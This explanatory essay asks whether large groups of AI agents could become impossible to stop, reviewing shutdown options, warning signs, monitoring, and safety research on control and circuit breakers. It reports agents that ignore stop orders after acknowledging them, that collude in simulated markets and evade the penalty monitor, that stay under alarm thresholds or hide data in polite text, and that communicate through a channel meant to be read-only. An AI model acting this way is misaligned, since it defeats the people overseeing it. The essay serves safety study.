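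The most drastic option is to explode nuclear weapons high above the Earth. Each explosion would send out an electromagnetic pulse that might damage electronics on the ground. Vermeer estimates that one explosion would produce a strong pulse over about 100,000 square kilometres, so covering a tenth of the world's land would take about 150 explosions. Even then, a building with metal walls and no windows would reduce the pulse inside about tenfold, and the AI might survive on protected machines. The pulses could cripple the power grids people need, and other nuclear states might mistake the explosions for an attack and retaliate.

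Shutting down the internet would be less destructive but very hard to do completely. One way is to disrupt the system that networks use to share routes for data. If all the largest network companies withdrew their routes at once, most of the internet would become unreachable. But many of these companies are outside the United States, and a capable AI might find other routes.

Another way is to disable the domain name system, which turns names, such as website names, into numerical addresses. Twelve organisations run its 13 root servers. Nine of these organisations are based in the United States, and the others are in Sweden, the Netherlands and Japan. However, other computers keep copies of the addresses, so most lookups would keep working for about a day. An AI that already had the numerical addresses would not need the lookups.

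People could also disconnect cables and exchange points, the buildings where networks join. Vermeer thinks disabling the 10 to 20 largest exchange points and some important groups of undersea cables would probably disrupt most traffic. But some connections would remain, because there are more than a thousand exchange points, as well as satellites and private cables. He doubts that people could close every exchange point, even with generous international cooperation.

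None of these measures would remove the AI from the computers it had already reached. People would have to find and delete it there while managing without the internet. The last option Vermeer considers is to send other AI programs to do this, including programs that hunt the rogue system. He regards that as speculative because these programs might fail or get out of control too. He concludes that the existing options are unlikely to be reliable and that governments should plan together before a crisis.

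Vermeer asks only what one country could do quickly, so his conclusion does not show that such an AI would be prepotent. Worldwide agreement would remove one of the main obstacles to withdrawing the internet's routes, since the network companies would be willing to help. Their staff could also turn off data centres that the United States could not reach alone. But agreement would not reveal hidden copies or replace the services people lost.

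### The cost of a broad stop

An accident at Amazon Web Services, the largest cloud provider, gives some idea of that loss. On 20 October 2025, two automatic programs that managed internet addresses in its northern Virginia data centres interfered with each other and left an important database service without an address, so other software could not find it. Engineers restored the address in under three hours, but services took about 15 hours to return to normal, partly because many machines were trying to reconnect at once. In the meantime, people around the world had trouble using payment apps, messaging services, games and doorbell cameras, and some customers of British banks could not reach their accounts.

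This was a fault in one region of one provider, and engineers were trying to end it quickly. A deliberate shutdown of several providers might have to last for weeks while people searched for surviving copies. Few businesses could go a month without taking payments, though many can manage a day. The slow recovery also suggests that people should plan how to restart a large system before stopping it.

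In another respect, the outage makes stopping AI look more disruptive than it would be. Amazon's fault disrupted ordinary software that had nothing to do with AI agents. If providers can turn off AI models while leaving storage, payments and messaging on, they can stop the agents with much less disruption. But if companies hand payments and messaging over to the agents, stopping only the AI would cause much the same disruption as shutting down the whole cloud.

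### Which groups could people stop now?

People's present ability to stop a group depends mostly on where its members run and who controls the computers:

| Group | Who could stop it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Thousands of agents that one company owns and hosts | The company, probably within hours | Noticing the danger and finding all the sub-agents |
| Agents with many owners that all need one company's model | The company that hosts the model | Owners may switch to another model |
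| Agents that use models from several companies in a few countries | The companies together, or their governments | Agreeing quickly and having the authority to act |
| Downloaded models on private computers in many countries | Their owners, if they are willing | Finding every copy |
| Agents that run essential services with no backup | Whoever controls their computers | Surviving without the services |

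Suppose a million agents are running, and five companies host 95% of them. If those companies all shut down their agents at once, 50,000 will remain. Whether people can stop the rest depends on how fast new ones start. If ten more companies in ten countries host the remaining agents, those countries will have to act too. If the agents run on the computers of 50,000 private owners, one order to a company won't be enough.

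A group of AI systems takes longer to shut down if it has many owners and spans many jurisdictions. These factors do not make the group prepotent by themselves, but it may spread or become essential during the delay.

As of 2026, no known group of AI systems seems to be impossible to stop. AI agents still need people to supply chips and electricity and to make repairs, and most of the work that keeps people alive could continue without the agents, though with great disruption in some places. If everyone agreed, people could probably stop any of today's groups by closing the data centres and then shutting down the remaining copies. That would become much harder if highly capable agents could run on ordinary computers, because closing the large data centres would no longer stop most of them.

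## How would anyone notice that a group had become unstoppable?

People could probably stop any of today's groups of AI systems if everyone agreed to, but that could change without anybody noticing. Critch and Krueger use the term *unrecognised prepotence*, or Type 1b, for the mistake a development team makes when it deploys a technology without realising that it is prepotent or will become so.

A team might make this mistake before release because it tested for prepotence badly or not at all. A system might also become prepotent after release, and Critch and Krueger give three reasons its developers might miss the change. The developers may receive too little information about the system in use, pay too little attention to the information they have, or study it carefully and still fail to foresee the change. In each case, they will have designed their safety measures for a less powerful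 system.

Critch and Krueger limit Type 1b to technologies with a single development team. They put everything else under Type 1a, uncoordinated development, whether or not anyone recognised the danger. Still, the danger is easier to overlook in a group. A company can test a powerful model before releasing it, but nobody releases a machine economy, so there is no obvious time to test one, and each owner examines only its own part.

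### Small changes that could cross a threshold

A group's abilities can change abruptly when people connect its members a little more closely. Suppose people add links at random between 10,000 AI systems. With 2,500 links, the largest connected cluster will probably contain a few dozen systems at most. With 7,500, it will contain about 5,800. The mathematicians Paul Erdős and Alfréd Rényi showed that the change begins when each system has one link on average. Here that takes 5,000 links, and someone adding the next one would have no reason to think it was special.

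A better coordinator could have a similar effect. *Role Differentiation as Ignition of a Collective Information Engine* (Puelma Touzel, 2026) models a population of agents that meet in pairs and do best when they take different roles, such as planning a job and carrying it out. An agent's past roles influence the one it takes next, and the loop gain measures how strongly this feedback reinforces itself. Differences between the agents fade if the loop gain is below 1 and grow into lasting roles if it is above 1.

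The loop gain depends partly on how the platform matches agents. If the gain is 0.6 when the platform pairs agents at random, pairing the highest-ranked with the lowest-ranked can double it to 1.2, which is enough for roles to form. The agents themselves have not changed, so tests of individual agents would not reveal the transition, as Puelma Touzel points out. The model is theoretical, and a population with settled roles is still far from prepotent.

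### When people become weaker

A group can also become prepotent without any change in the machines, if people lose the capacity to resist them. When this makes a deployed system unsurvivable, Critch and Krueger call it *conversion by external failures*. They classify it as a form of involuntary deployment (Type 1d) because the developers did not intend it.

In the earlier example of replacement, people who could stop 50 systems an hour could eliminate any group of fewer than about 833. Suppose the owners keep a group at 700. If budget cuts then leave only enough staff to stop 40 an hour, the threshold falls to about 667 and people can no longer eliminate the group, but someone who monitored only the machines would see no change.

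The decline in human abilities could be more general. To detect such *human enfeeblement*, Critch and Krueger recommend tracking attention span, numeracy, literacy, working memory, interpersonal skills and physical health. They note that much of the research on how technology affects these abilities is observational, so causes are hard to establish.

Such measures might miss the loss of a rare skill. A country's average numeracy could stay the same while the last 200 engineers who knew how to run its power grid by hand retired. Those engineers might matter more than average numeracy for stopping a particular group of AI systems.

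### Why testing each member is not enough

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) gives a small example of how tests of individual agents can mislead. Two agents have one harmless ability each, and a forbidden ability requires both. Tests of either agent alone don't find the forbidden ability, but the two together have it. Spera looked for joint requirements like this in 900 records of tasks that use several tools, and found them in 42.6%. Most such combinations are presumably harmless.

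Tests of whether people can stop a system have the same weakness. Suppose an inspector switches a system off and passes it if it is still off an hour later. In a group of six systems, two store backup copies of every member, two watch for missing members, and two can rent computers. Restarting a member takes all three abilities.

The inspector tests every system alone, every pair and every set of three, switching off each member in turn. All 41 sets pass, because at most two systems remain on at any time and they cannot have all three abilities between them. But when all six run together, any member that the inspector switches off comes back. In a group with one system of each kind, the backup store stays off when the inspector stops it. If the group gains just one more backup store, the first one comes back.

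People could still stop the group of six by switching off both backup stores at once, but they would have to know which systems those were. Testing larger sets soon becomes impractical, since 1,000 systems form about 41 billion sets of four. Spera shows that a computer can quickly work out everything a group can do if people supply a complete list of which abilities combine to produce which others. Such a list would be hard to write for agents that keep finding new uses for their tools.

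Mathematics also limits what any test can establish in advance. Franco and Gershenson (2026), in *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified*, consider an agent that runs one program and, if that program finishes, runs a dangerous one. Predicting whether the agent will do harm means predicting whether the first program will finish. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this for every program, so no test can work for every agent. If memory and running time are limited, the prediction is possible in principle, but no efficient general method is known. People can still prove that a particular simple system is safe, or watch what a group does.

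### Signs that a group has gained new abilities

Tomašev and colleagues think general intelligence might first appear in a network of narrower agents, and they suggest some signs to watch for. Groups of agents might routinely complete tasks that no member can do alone, across many kinds of work, or new collaborations might produce new abilities more often. Observers could also map which agents deal with which, called the *interaction graph*, and look for stable clusters whose members exchange a lot of data. A sudden jump in problem-solving would be especially worrying if the agents were also accumulating resources and coordinating more closely.

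These signs may be hard to read. People and programs delete, copy and restart agents all the time, so a cluster might do the same job for months with different members every day. Tomašev and colleagues also expect advanced agents to stay just below any fixed limit that triggers an alarm. They recommend changing the limits and hiding them from the agents, as in a financial audit.

This problem can arise even if no agent intends to hide anything. Critch and Krueger point out that a selection process might favour systems whose dangerous abilities are hard to see. For example, if regulators closed every large cluster they found, the surviving clusters would tend to be spread over many platforms.

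Even deciding what counts as normal is difficult. Factories use control charts, which plot a measurement over time and raise an alarm when it leaves its usual range. *Control Charts for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) explains that agents drift as they interact, so a fixed range soon becomes useless, and proposes charts that adapt. But an adaptive chart may treat a slow, dangerous change as normal. For example, if an alarm sounds only when activity rises by more than 5% in a week, growth of 3% a week will never set it off, even though activity will more than quadruple in a year.

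Puelma Touzel's model predicts a more specific warning sign. As the loop gain approaches 1, the variation in the agents' records of past roles grows in proportion to 1/(1 − gain). It is twice its base level at a gain of 0.5, ten times at 0.9 and a hundred times at 0.99. Someone with access to the records could therefore see the transition coming if the gain rose slowly enough.

A long quiet period after the first transition would not be reassuring. Puelma Touzel compares two simulated populations that each develop one set of roles at a gain of 1 and then seem to settle. The remaining roles all appear at a gain of 13 in one population and 104 in the other. Before those roles appear, the records of past roles would distinguish the two populations, but a count of the roles already formed would not. But the platform's operator controls those records and has no commercial incentive to share them.

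Where a group's agents interact determines who could monitor the whole group. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, explains that a company can monitor its own agents, and a platform operator can map how its customers' agents interact. On the open internet, nobody can see all the interactions, and the infrastructure for monitoring them does not exist. Agents might also develop ways of communicating that people cannot read.

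Good records are not enough if nobody analyses them for the group as a whole. *From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (Ruan, 2026) describes a detailed design for an economy of AI agents, with tamper-resistant logs of their decisions. Ruan acknowledges that the design has no mechanism for detecting whether general intelligence emerges, because it monitors individual agents and pairs but not the whole network of interactions. The inspector who tested all 15 pairs in the group of six would have missed the danger for the same reason.

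### Criteria for the capacity to build prepotent AI

People could also look for danger earlier by tracking the resources of groups that build AI. Critch and Krueger's twenty-sixth research direction is to find out which resources a research group would need to develop a prepotent system, and which would be enough. These might include certain amounts of data, processing power or communication bandwidth. Governments could then require groups with more than a set amount to register and accept audits, much as American farms face extra rules once they store more than a certain amount of fuel.

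Researchers cannot safely find these levels by building prepotent systems. Critch and Krueger suggest starting with games and measuring how much extra speed, memory or parallel computing one player needs to dominate another. Eventually, a theory might predict which of two systems would dominate without a contest.

Such a theory could be useful long before machines threatened humanity. Critch and Krueger call one party *relatively prepotent* if it would be competitively dominant over another. They imagine a treaty in which two populations agree not to develop AI that would give either this advantage over the other. The theory might also help estimate what machines would need to dominate all of humanity.

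Critch and Krueger also warn that experiments in which AI systems compete for dominance could select for general tendencies that lead to prepotence over humanity. They add that publishing the results could show malicious people which resources to acquire, and that published limits might encourage developers to stay just below them, as drivers do with speed limits.

A registration rule that applies to each company separately can also miss a group of systems that work closely together. Suppose developers must register if they have 100 units of computing power, and 200 companies have 95 units each. None has to register, but together they have 19,000 units. To catch such a group, regulators would have to count connected systems together, so they would again need a map of who deals with whom.

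### Measuring whether people can still stop a group

A group's ability is not evidence that it is unstoppable, however great that ability is. OpenAI could have switched off its Navier–Stokes agents at any time. The signs described by Tomašev and colleagues are about what a group can do, so they mainly help people judge whether it could transform the world. To judge that, people should also watch how much energy, land and material the machines control, and how much human work they still need.

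Finding out whether people can stop a group requires different measurements. The mechanisms that make groups hard to stop suggest three possible ones: how long people would need to stop a given share of the systems, how quickly the group would grow back, and which essential services people would lose by stopping it. These are inferences from the argument about prepotence, not established tests.

The stopping time could give an early warning. With 50 stops an hour, as in the earlier example, people would need these times to halve groups of different sizes:

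| Systems running at the start | Time to halve the group if no new ones start | Time to halve it if 6 start each hour per 100 running |
|---|---|---|
| 400 | 4 hours | 6 hours |
| 600 | 6 hours | 14 hours |
| 800 | 8 hours | 43 hours |
| 900 | 9 hours | Never |

People may be about to lose the ability to stop a group if the time needed to stop it rises much faster than its size. Doubling a group's size normally doubles the time needed to halve it, but if stopped systems are replaced, going from 400 systems to 800 makes halving take almost seven times as long, because 800 is close to the size at which the group becomes unstoppable. The measured time should include noticing the problem and finding the systems, which took OpenAI days in the attack on Hugging Face.

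To measure regrowth, people could stop a sample of the systems and count how many run again over the following days. Owners would have to place no new orders during the trial, since prepotence depends on what would happen if everyone agreed to stop. The estimate would need to be precise. If the replacement rate could be anywhere from 4% to 8% an hour, the threshold could be anywhere from 1,250 systems down to 625, and a group of 1,000 could be above or below it. A trial that stopped only 5% of the systems might exaggerate regrowth, because the other 95% would be available to restore them.

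Small trials are even less informative about dependence, because the remaining systems can take over the work of the stopped ones. It might be better to compare how long people could live on their reserves with how long they would need to restore essential services without AI. Suppose a country has four months of food and could rebuild its distribution without AI in two. If the rebuilding time grows by a month every year, as equipment disappears and staff retire, the safety margin will be gone after two years. People could estimate the rebuilding time by running one region without the AI systems for a few days.

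Some figures of these kinds already exist, such as the recovery times after the Amazon outage and the rate at which collusion returned after Cahyono replaced an agent. But they come from unrelated cases, and we would need repeated measurements of the same group to tell whether it is becoming harder to stop.

If a trial shutdown succeeds, it shows that people could stop the group at its size that day, but the group may have grown since. A failed trial does not prove that the group is unstoppable, because some owners may have refused to take part or the staff may have used a poor method.

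A company can test at any time how long its own agents take to shut down. Running the same test on a group with many owners would be much harder. Reid and colleagues report that no mechanism exists for halting agents across platforms on the open internet, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it triggered such a halt. The owners would first have to agree on a common stop signal and on who would pay for the interruption.

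## What safety work would be needed?

Critch and Krueger list research that could start immediately for most kinds of delegation, but not for one stakeholder's control of many AI systems. For that case they name only problems, such as the danger of shutting down most of a group but not all of it. They expect that applying the methods for a single system to each system in turn would not be enough, and they leave the search for other solutions to their readers.

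Network engineering has some simple precedents. For example, engineers can shut down a faulty device remotely or put idle virtual machines to sleep. But these methods assume that devices follow fixed rules, whereas AI agents learn much of their behaviour. In addition, most descriptions of the methods are in patents, which companies write to settle ownership disputes rather than to teach.

Researchers have begun to fill this gap since 2020. Tomašev and colleagues have proposed a governed market for AI agents, Perez has set out what a law of stopping would need, and several research groups have tried individual measures on a small scale.

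### Understanding a group well enough to control it

Some of the other research directions in ARCHES would help, because people cannot reliably control a group of AI systems they do not understand. Direction 13, *rigorous coordination models*, is to develop a mathematical theory of how several AI systems pursue one goal. Engineers might use such a theory to prove that a particular group is unlikely to become prepotent.

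Critch and Krueger suggest starting from the *decentralised partially observable Markov decision process* (Dec-POMDP), which has these parts:

- a set of agents, each with its own possible actions and observations;
- a set of states that the world can be in;
- the probability of each next state, given the present state and what all the agents do;
- the probability of each combination of observations that the agents then make;
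- one reward, which depends on the state and the agents' actions and which all the agents share.

Each agent must act only on its own observations. The problem is to find a rule for each agent so that together the agents earn the highest expected reward.

For example, two AI systems might each run half of a power grid. There is a fault on 10% of days, and each system's alarm independently detects it with probability 0.9. The harm is 1 unit if both halves shut down, 10 if only one does, and 20 if both keep running during a fault. If each system shuts down only when its own alarm sounds, the expected harm is about 0.28 units a day, mostly from days when only one alarm detects the fault. If each system can also send the other one bit to say its alarm has sounded, both can shut down whenever either alarm sounds, and the expected harm falls to about 0.12 units a day.

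Larger problems soon become very hard. A system that makes five decisions in a row, with two possible observations and two possible actions each time, has about 2.1 billion possible rules. Two such systems have more than four quintillion combinations of rules. The shared reward is a more basic limitation, because it suits a company's own fleet but not a machine economy, whose members serve rival owners.

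A good theory of coordination could also help machines form a group that people cannot stop. Critch and Krueger therefore think that coordination methods that let a person take part as one of the agents may be considerably safer, though the methods available in 2020 did not seem well suited to this.

Direction 14, *interpretable machine language*, aims to keep messages between AI systems readable. A developer could train a machine to write as if a person might be reading, by having people check occasional messages and heavily penalizing the machine for any they could not understand. If a private code saved the machine one unit of effort per message, and people checked one message in a thousand, the penalty would have to exceed 1,000 units to outweigh the effort saved. At that rate, people would have had to read 2,700 of the messages that OpenAI's agents sent while working on Navier–Stokes.

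Such training could backfire by rewarding messages that satisfy readers without accurately informing them. Agents might also hide information in ordinary text, which is called steganography. For example, if they used "thanks" for 0 and "thank you" for 1, 2.7 million polite messages could carry about 340 kilobytes of hidden data, enough for a short novel.

Direction 16, *interpretable hierarchical reporting*, is about overseeing large numbers of systems. AI "middle managers" would summarise the work of the systems below them for the managers above, with a person at the top. If each manager supervises ten others, that person can oversee a million systems six levels down. Critch and Krueger hope that with such cheap oversight, companies and governments wouldn't have to choose between losing money and losing control.

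Reports can lose information on the way up, however. If each manager passes on 90% of serious warnings, only 59% of those from the lowest level will get through the five managers between it and the top. A company could instead put a person in every supervisory post, which would take about 111,000 people for a million systems. That would be expensive, but Critch and Krueger point out that it would preserve human jobs and skills. A company might also use the hierarchy to run more systems with the same few people, in which case the research would have made the systems more capable without making them safer.

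### Sharing control and preventing unsafe changes

Under Direction 25, *shareable execution control*, several parties would each control part of how an AI system runs. If the Alpha Institute worries about the risks the Beta Institute might take, each could give the other some control over its system. The simplest method is a program that will not run until several people have entered their passwords. Developers might also split a trained model into parts that are useless separately and give each part to a different institution.

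The difficulty is deciding how many parties must agree to stop the system. Suppose that 20 institutions share control and each has a 5% chance per year of wanting to stop it for a bad reason. If any one of them can stop it alone, the chance of at least one unjustified stop is 64% a year. If all 20 have to agree, a single corrupt or careless institution can keep a dangerous system running. Requiring any five to agree reduces the chance of an unjustified stop to about 0.3% a year, if the institutions' mistakes are independent.

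Critch and Krueger warn that someone who gained access to an AI system's shutdown mechanism could threaten a society that relied on the system. They treat this as a reason not to build AI whose sudden loss would cause widespread harm.

Direction 28, *reimplementation security*, aims to prevent people from modifying an AI system in ways that make a whole group unsafe. Developers could scramble a program's code so that others can use it but not easily understand or alter it. They could also let engineers test changes without reading all the code, and governments could monitor the hardware needed to reverse-engineer the system. These measures would make it harder for one careless owner to remove a safeguard that others rely on.

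But the same techniques could keep people from repairing a dangerous system. Critch and Krueger imagine AI-based malware that makes it extremely difficult to restore a computer to a clean state. Wiping disks is one of the main ways to defeat machines that restart one another, so protecting code too well could make a group of them harder to stop.

### Roles that people can keep

The aim of direction 29, *human-compatible equilibria*, is to find economic and social roles in which nobody has much reason to replace a person with a machine. Critch and Krueger illustrate the problem with Alice, who writes a blog to attract customers to her small business. Her competitors hire firms that tailor blogs to search engines, so she hires one too. At first it designs only the layout, then it chooses the headlines, and eventually it writes everything. Alice never wants to give up writing, but at each step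 she would lose customers by refusing.

To study when such replacement stops, Critch and Krueger use *program equilibrium*, a concept Moshe Tennenholtz introduced in 2004. Two players each submit a program, and each program can read the other's code before it acts. The programs are in equilibrium if neither player would gain by submitting a different one.

In one example, both players earn 3 if their programs cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, its player earns 5 and the other earns nothing. If the programs can't read each other's code, each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, so both earn 1. But if they can, both players can submit the program "Cooperate if the other program is identical to this one; otherwise defect." The programs match, so they cooperate and each player earns 3. If one player switched to any other program, the other player's program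 would defect, and the player who switched would earn at most 1.

A program that cooperates only with identical code would also defect against a person, who has no code to show. Identical code is a crude test, and Critch proved in 2019 that programs with different code can cooperate by proving facts about each other, but this still excludes people. Critch and Krueger suggest modelling a person's decisions as a program, which could stand in for the person when an AI system decides whether to cooperate. This would protect the person only as far as the model was accurate, and only if the AI system accepted it.

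Critch and Krueger acknowledge that this research might instead produce populations of AI systems that interact very stably with one another but badly with people. A law reserving certain jobs for humans would be a simpler way to keep people in the economy, but governments would have to enforce it against companies that could save money by breaking it.

### Systems that protect humanity

Critch and Krueger define an *existential safety system* as an organisation of people, automated tools or both that exists mainly to protect the public from threats to human survival. It might watch for factories capable of building a destructive technology, forecast dangerous inventions or warn of conflicts between states, companies or AI systems. It might also be involved in ordering powerful AI systems to shut down.

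The last of these tasks comes closest to what a group with many owners requires, since no single owner can stop the whole group. But whoever controlled the safety system could shut down a competitor or an enemy. Critch and Krueger expect that states would therefore insist on sharing control of it, and that it might never exist if they could not agree. If a highly automated version could overpower every other AI system in the world, people might be unable to stop it.

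### Four layers of protection for a market of agents

The most detailed plan for managing a large group comes from Tomašev and colleagues, who would have AI agents trade with one another in a controlled market. They expect any single safeguard to fail sometimes, so they combine four layers:

| Layer | Purpose | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Market design | To influence what agents do through rules and prices | Limited contact with the outside world, charges for harm to others, circuit breakers, registered identities |
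| Baseline agent safety | To admit only agents that are reliable and that people can interrupt | Tests against attacks, a means of interruption, a separate enclosure for each agent |
| Monitoring and oversight | To catch what the first two layers miss | Live tracking of risks, independent human inspectors, simulated attacks |
| Regulation | To hold people responsible and set limits from outside | Legal liability, insurance, limits on concentrated power, international agreements |

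The layers are much stronger together if they fail for different reasons. If all four relied on the same records of agents' actions, one way of falsifying those records could defeat them all.

Much of the plan relies on prices. An agent would pay a high fee for filling a shared database with text that was 95% redundant with the existing contents, because this would slow every other agent's searches. Safe agents may cost more to run, so customers might choose unsafe ones. Tomašev and colleagues hope that safety certificates would let safe agents charge more, though they admit that the risks of complex tasks are hard to estimate in advance.

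AI agents may not respond to markets as people do. *Competitive Market Behavior of LLMs* (2026) put language models into double auctions, in which buyers and sellers both announce prices. Their trades approached the competitive price less reliably than human trades do. *Agent Bazaar* (2026) found that AI sellers could undercut one another until they were charging less than their costs. An agent that offers the lowest price may help its customer while contributing to the market's collapse. Rules that work for human traders would therefore need to be tested again with AI agents.

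One such test suggests that enforcement matters much more than written rules. In *Institutional AI*, Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues (2026) simulated markets in which two AI firms decided how much of several products to make. The firms could collude by dividing the products between them. The researchers ran the markets 90 times without rules, 90 times with a ban on collusion in the firms' instructions, and 90 times with automatic penalties. In the last case, a program monitored the firms' public output and could warn a firm, fine it up to all its profit for a round, or suspend it from the market.

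Severe collusion occurred in 50% of runs without rules, 44% with the written ban and 5.6% with penalties. The ban did not reliably help, and firms running on GPT-5 Mini colluded more on average with the ban than without it. However, the program that imposed the penalties tracked concentration and specialisation, the same two measures the researchers used to score collusion. Some firms may have learned to avoid what the program could detect. The markets also had only two firms, and neither could leave to trade elsewhere.

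### Circuit breakers

Tomašev and colleagues propose circuit breakers that would respond to signs such as a sudden rise in transactions between agents, or one group buying an unusually large share of the computing power. The circuit breakers would first act locally, such as by slowing particular agents or charging them more for each transaction. If that failed, they could pause all non-essential activity in the market until inspectors understood what had happened. This extends the idea behind the five-second halt of 2010 from one exchange to an economy of agents.

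*Machine Spirits* (2026) supports the case for a circuit breaker. In its simulations, asset markets with a mixture of language models could behave very differently from one another even without an outside shock, and profitable agents could make prices more volatile. A circuit breaker triggered only by bad news or a malfunction might therefore not activate when it is needed. Testing each model in its own market would also not show how a mixture would behave.

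Frequent false alarms would tempt operators to turn the circuit breaker off. A breaker that checks the market every minute and is wrong once in 10,000 checks will interrupt trading about once a week. Such mistakes do less harm if the breaker's first responses are mild and local.

### Identities tied to legal owners

Under the same plan, every agent would have a cryptographic identity that others could not forge, and the market would link that identity to a verified person or company. If one agent created another, the link would carry over to the new agent. Investigators could then trace any action to an owner who was legally responsible for it.

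Registered identities would also help limit replacement, because the market could cap how many agents each owner ran. If 10,000 owners could each have at most 100 agents, the group could never exceed a million, however quickly new agents started. Cancelling a dangerous agent's identity would keep it out of the market even if another machine restarted it.

*Agent Bazaar* shows why it matters who is behind each identity. In its simulations, one AI agent could pose as many sellers and describe each fraudulent offer differently, so the offers looked unrelated. A register of owners would expose this if all the identities led to the same person, but it would be less useful against someone who set up ten companies or stole other owners' keys.

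### Interruption that follows the work

Stopping an agent does not help much if it has already handed its task to others. Tomašev and colleagues therefore want the market to track every task that one agent delegates to another, so that a stop order can reach the agents now doing the work. They also call for a safe way to resume if the interruption was a mistake.

The records would have to be nearly complete. In the earlier example of an agent with 120 sub-agents on four levels, a stop order would miss about four agents on average if 1% of the delegations went unrecorded. A single missing record near the top could hide 40 agents.

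The order to stop also has to work when it arrives. In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) gave AI agents a routine check of a server and, partway through, told them to stop. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini kept working in all 40 runs. In half of those runs, the order came as a message in the conversation, and the agents acknowledged it every time but carried on. Gemini 2.5 Flash stopped in 80% of runs. Munirathinam then changed the program that ran the agent so that it ended the agent's work as soon as it detected the order. This stopped all 120 runs across six models, while only 23% of agents stopped voluntarily on the same task.

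These models were old by late 2026, and newer ones may obey more often. The mechanism outside the model does not depend on obedience, so it is a better basis for a safety rule. But each owner would have to install it, and in this experiment it stopped only one agent at a time and never had to track down tasks which that agent had given to others.

Stopping agents with several owners is harder, because different companies control the points where people can intervene, such as the model and the servers. None of the laws Perez examined provides for stopping a system at several of these points at once. He wants governments to require the companies to maintain a way to stop the system at each point and to use it when ordered. The agent should have no part in deciding whether an order is valid, and the companies should check that the sender has the authority to give it.

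The response to Conficker, a computer worm that began spreading in November 2008, shows the limits of voluntary cooperation. Security companies, internet registries and service providers worked together to contain it, but one participant recalled that the coalition "couldn't force anyone to do anything they didn't want to do". A group of AI agents with many owners would present the same problem if some owners refused to help.

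### Agents outside the market

All these measures assume that agents stay inside a market with enforceable rules. Tomašev and colleagues recognise the difficulty of keeping them there, which they call *the leakage problem*. Agents are valuable because they can affect the real world, but every channel they use to do so is also a possible way out of the market.

One remedy is to have people approve every important action by an agent that affects the outside world. If a million agents each took one such action an hour, and each approval took a minute, almost 17,000 people would have to be working at all times. Tomašev and colleagues accept that capable agents might overwhelm or manipulate the people checking them. They suggest starting with narrow, well-defined uses and testing different designs before allowing agents more contact with the outside world.

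Even within a single company, designers may overlook a channel that agents can use to communicate. In the OpenAI test whose agents attacked Hugging Face in July 2026, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages through a shared store of software components that they were meant only to read. OpenAI had deliberately reduced some safeguards for this test, so it does not show how often a well-protected enclosure would fail. Perez notes that none of the laws he surveyed covers stopping a group by closing the channel its members use to communicate.

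Many agents might never enter the market. Someone who runs a downloaded model on a private computer has no need to register it unless other people refuse to deal with unregistered agents. Either the market would have to be valuable enough that nearly all owners wanted to join, or governments would have to make membership compulsory. Stricter rules give more protection against the agents inside the market, but they also give owners more reason to leave, which could increase the number of agents that nobody oversees.

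The market would need someone to run its register and enforce its rules, and this central control is itself a risk. Tomašev and colleagues warn that powerful people, or the agents themselves, might take over these functions and could then disable the safeguards or use them against others. The proposal is also still largely a research plan, with many of its measures not yet worked out in practice.

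### What this work would leave uncovered

The proposed work deals very unevenly with the four mechanisms that can make a group unstoppable:

| Mechanism | Work that would help | Main gap |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement | Registered identities, limits on new agents, circuit breakers | Agents outside the market |
| Redundancy | Interruption that follows delegated tasks, powers to stop agents at several points at once | Unrecorded tasks and uncooperative owners |
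| Mutual restoration | Coordinated stops, cancelled identities | Hidden copies, and code that people cannot repair |
| Dependence | People at every level of supervision, human-compatible equilibria, services that work without AI | Little tested work on how to keep essential services going |

In the earlier model, if measures against replacement, such as limits on new agents, cut the replacement rate from 6 an hour per 100 running systems to 1, the threshold would rise from 833 systems to 5,000.

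The largest gap in safety work is people's dependence on AI agents. The strongest circuit breaker in Tomašev and colleagues' plan would pause only non-essential activity, so the agents that people could not live without would keep running. Making every agent easier to switch off would not help either.

Perez includes fallback services that do not rely on AI in his proposals for legal reform. These services need not replace everything the agents do. The country with four months of stored food would need ten months to rebuild. If a fallback service delivered 60% of the food people needed, the stores would have to supply only the other 40% and would last the full ten months. Working out which services need a fallback and keeping people trained to run it is ordinary emergency planning that requires no breakthrough in AI, but somebody has to pay for equipment and staff that may seem unnecessary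 for years.

Changes that remain after the machines stop need a different kind of safety work. Charging agents for the harm they do to others is one of the few measures here that could help, because it applies while the harm is building up. A high enough charge could have limited the total amount of long-lasting gas from the 10,000 factories that each released a little.

### Preventing collective prepotence or making it survivable

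Safety work can try to prevent any group of AI systems from becoming prepotent, or to ensure that humanity would survive if one did. Critch and Krueger's Direction 18, on the purposes that AI systems pass on to systems they create, includes both approaches. Developers could build systems that never create others, which would help prevent prepotence by limiting the group's ability to replace systems that are stopped. They could also try to build systems whose descendants would all continue to protect human survival. Both approaches still need a more precise definition of what it means for one system to create another. A method for passing on a good purpose could also pass on a bad one.

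A strong reason to put prevention first is that people can test it. They can stop a group, see what happens and correct their mistakes. But the decisive test of whether humanity would survive a prepotent group would be to let a group become prepotent, and by definition people could not reverse the result.

Prevention could still fail, so work on survival may be useful as a second line of defence. Suppose there is a 10% chance that some group becomes prepotent, and an 80% chance that humanity would then die out. The overall risk is 8%. Research that halved the chance of dying out to 40% would reduce the overall risk to 4%. But if the research made people so confident that the chance of a prepotent group rose above 20%, the overall risk would be higher than the original 8%.

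The two aims can also conflict. A group that protected humanity permanently would have to resist people who wanted to misuse it, and that resistance could stop others from correcting its mistakes. Tamper-proof code might therefore make a good prepotent group safer while making it harder to prevent a bad one.

Better coordination among AI systems could help or hinder either aim. The two systems that ran the power grid could shut down safely because each could signal the other when its alarm sounded. The same connection could let one system instruct the other to restart it after an engineer had switched it off. If a group became prepotent, its members might agree to protect the air and farmland that people need. They might also agree to divide the planet among themselves, as the three automated businesses do in one version of the Production Web.

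Slowing AI development would give researchers more time to learn which kinds of coordination are safe. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies called for an international ability to control the pace of automated AI development. In September, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, proposed that independent evaluators work inside the companies and that the companies coordinate checks as their systems became more capable. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind endorsed the idea the same day. Perez observes that such proposals do not settle how anyone would stop systems already running.

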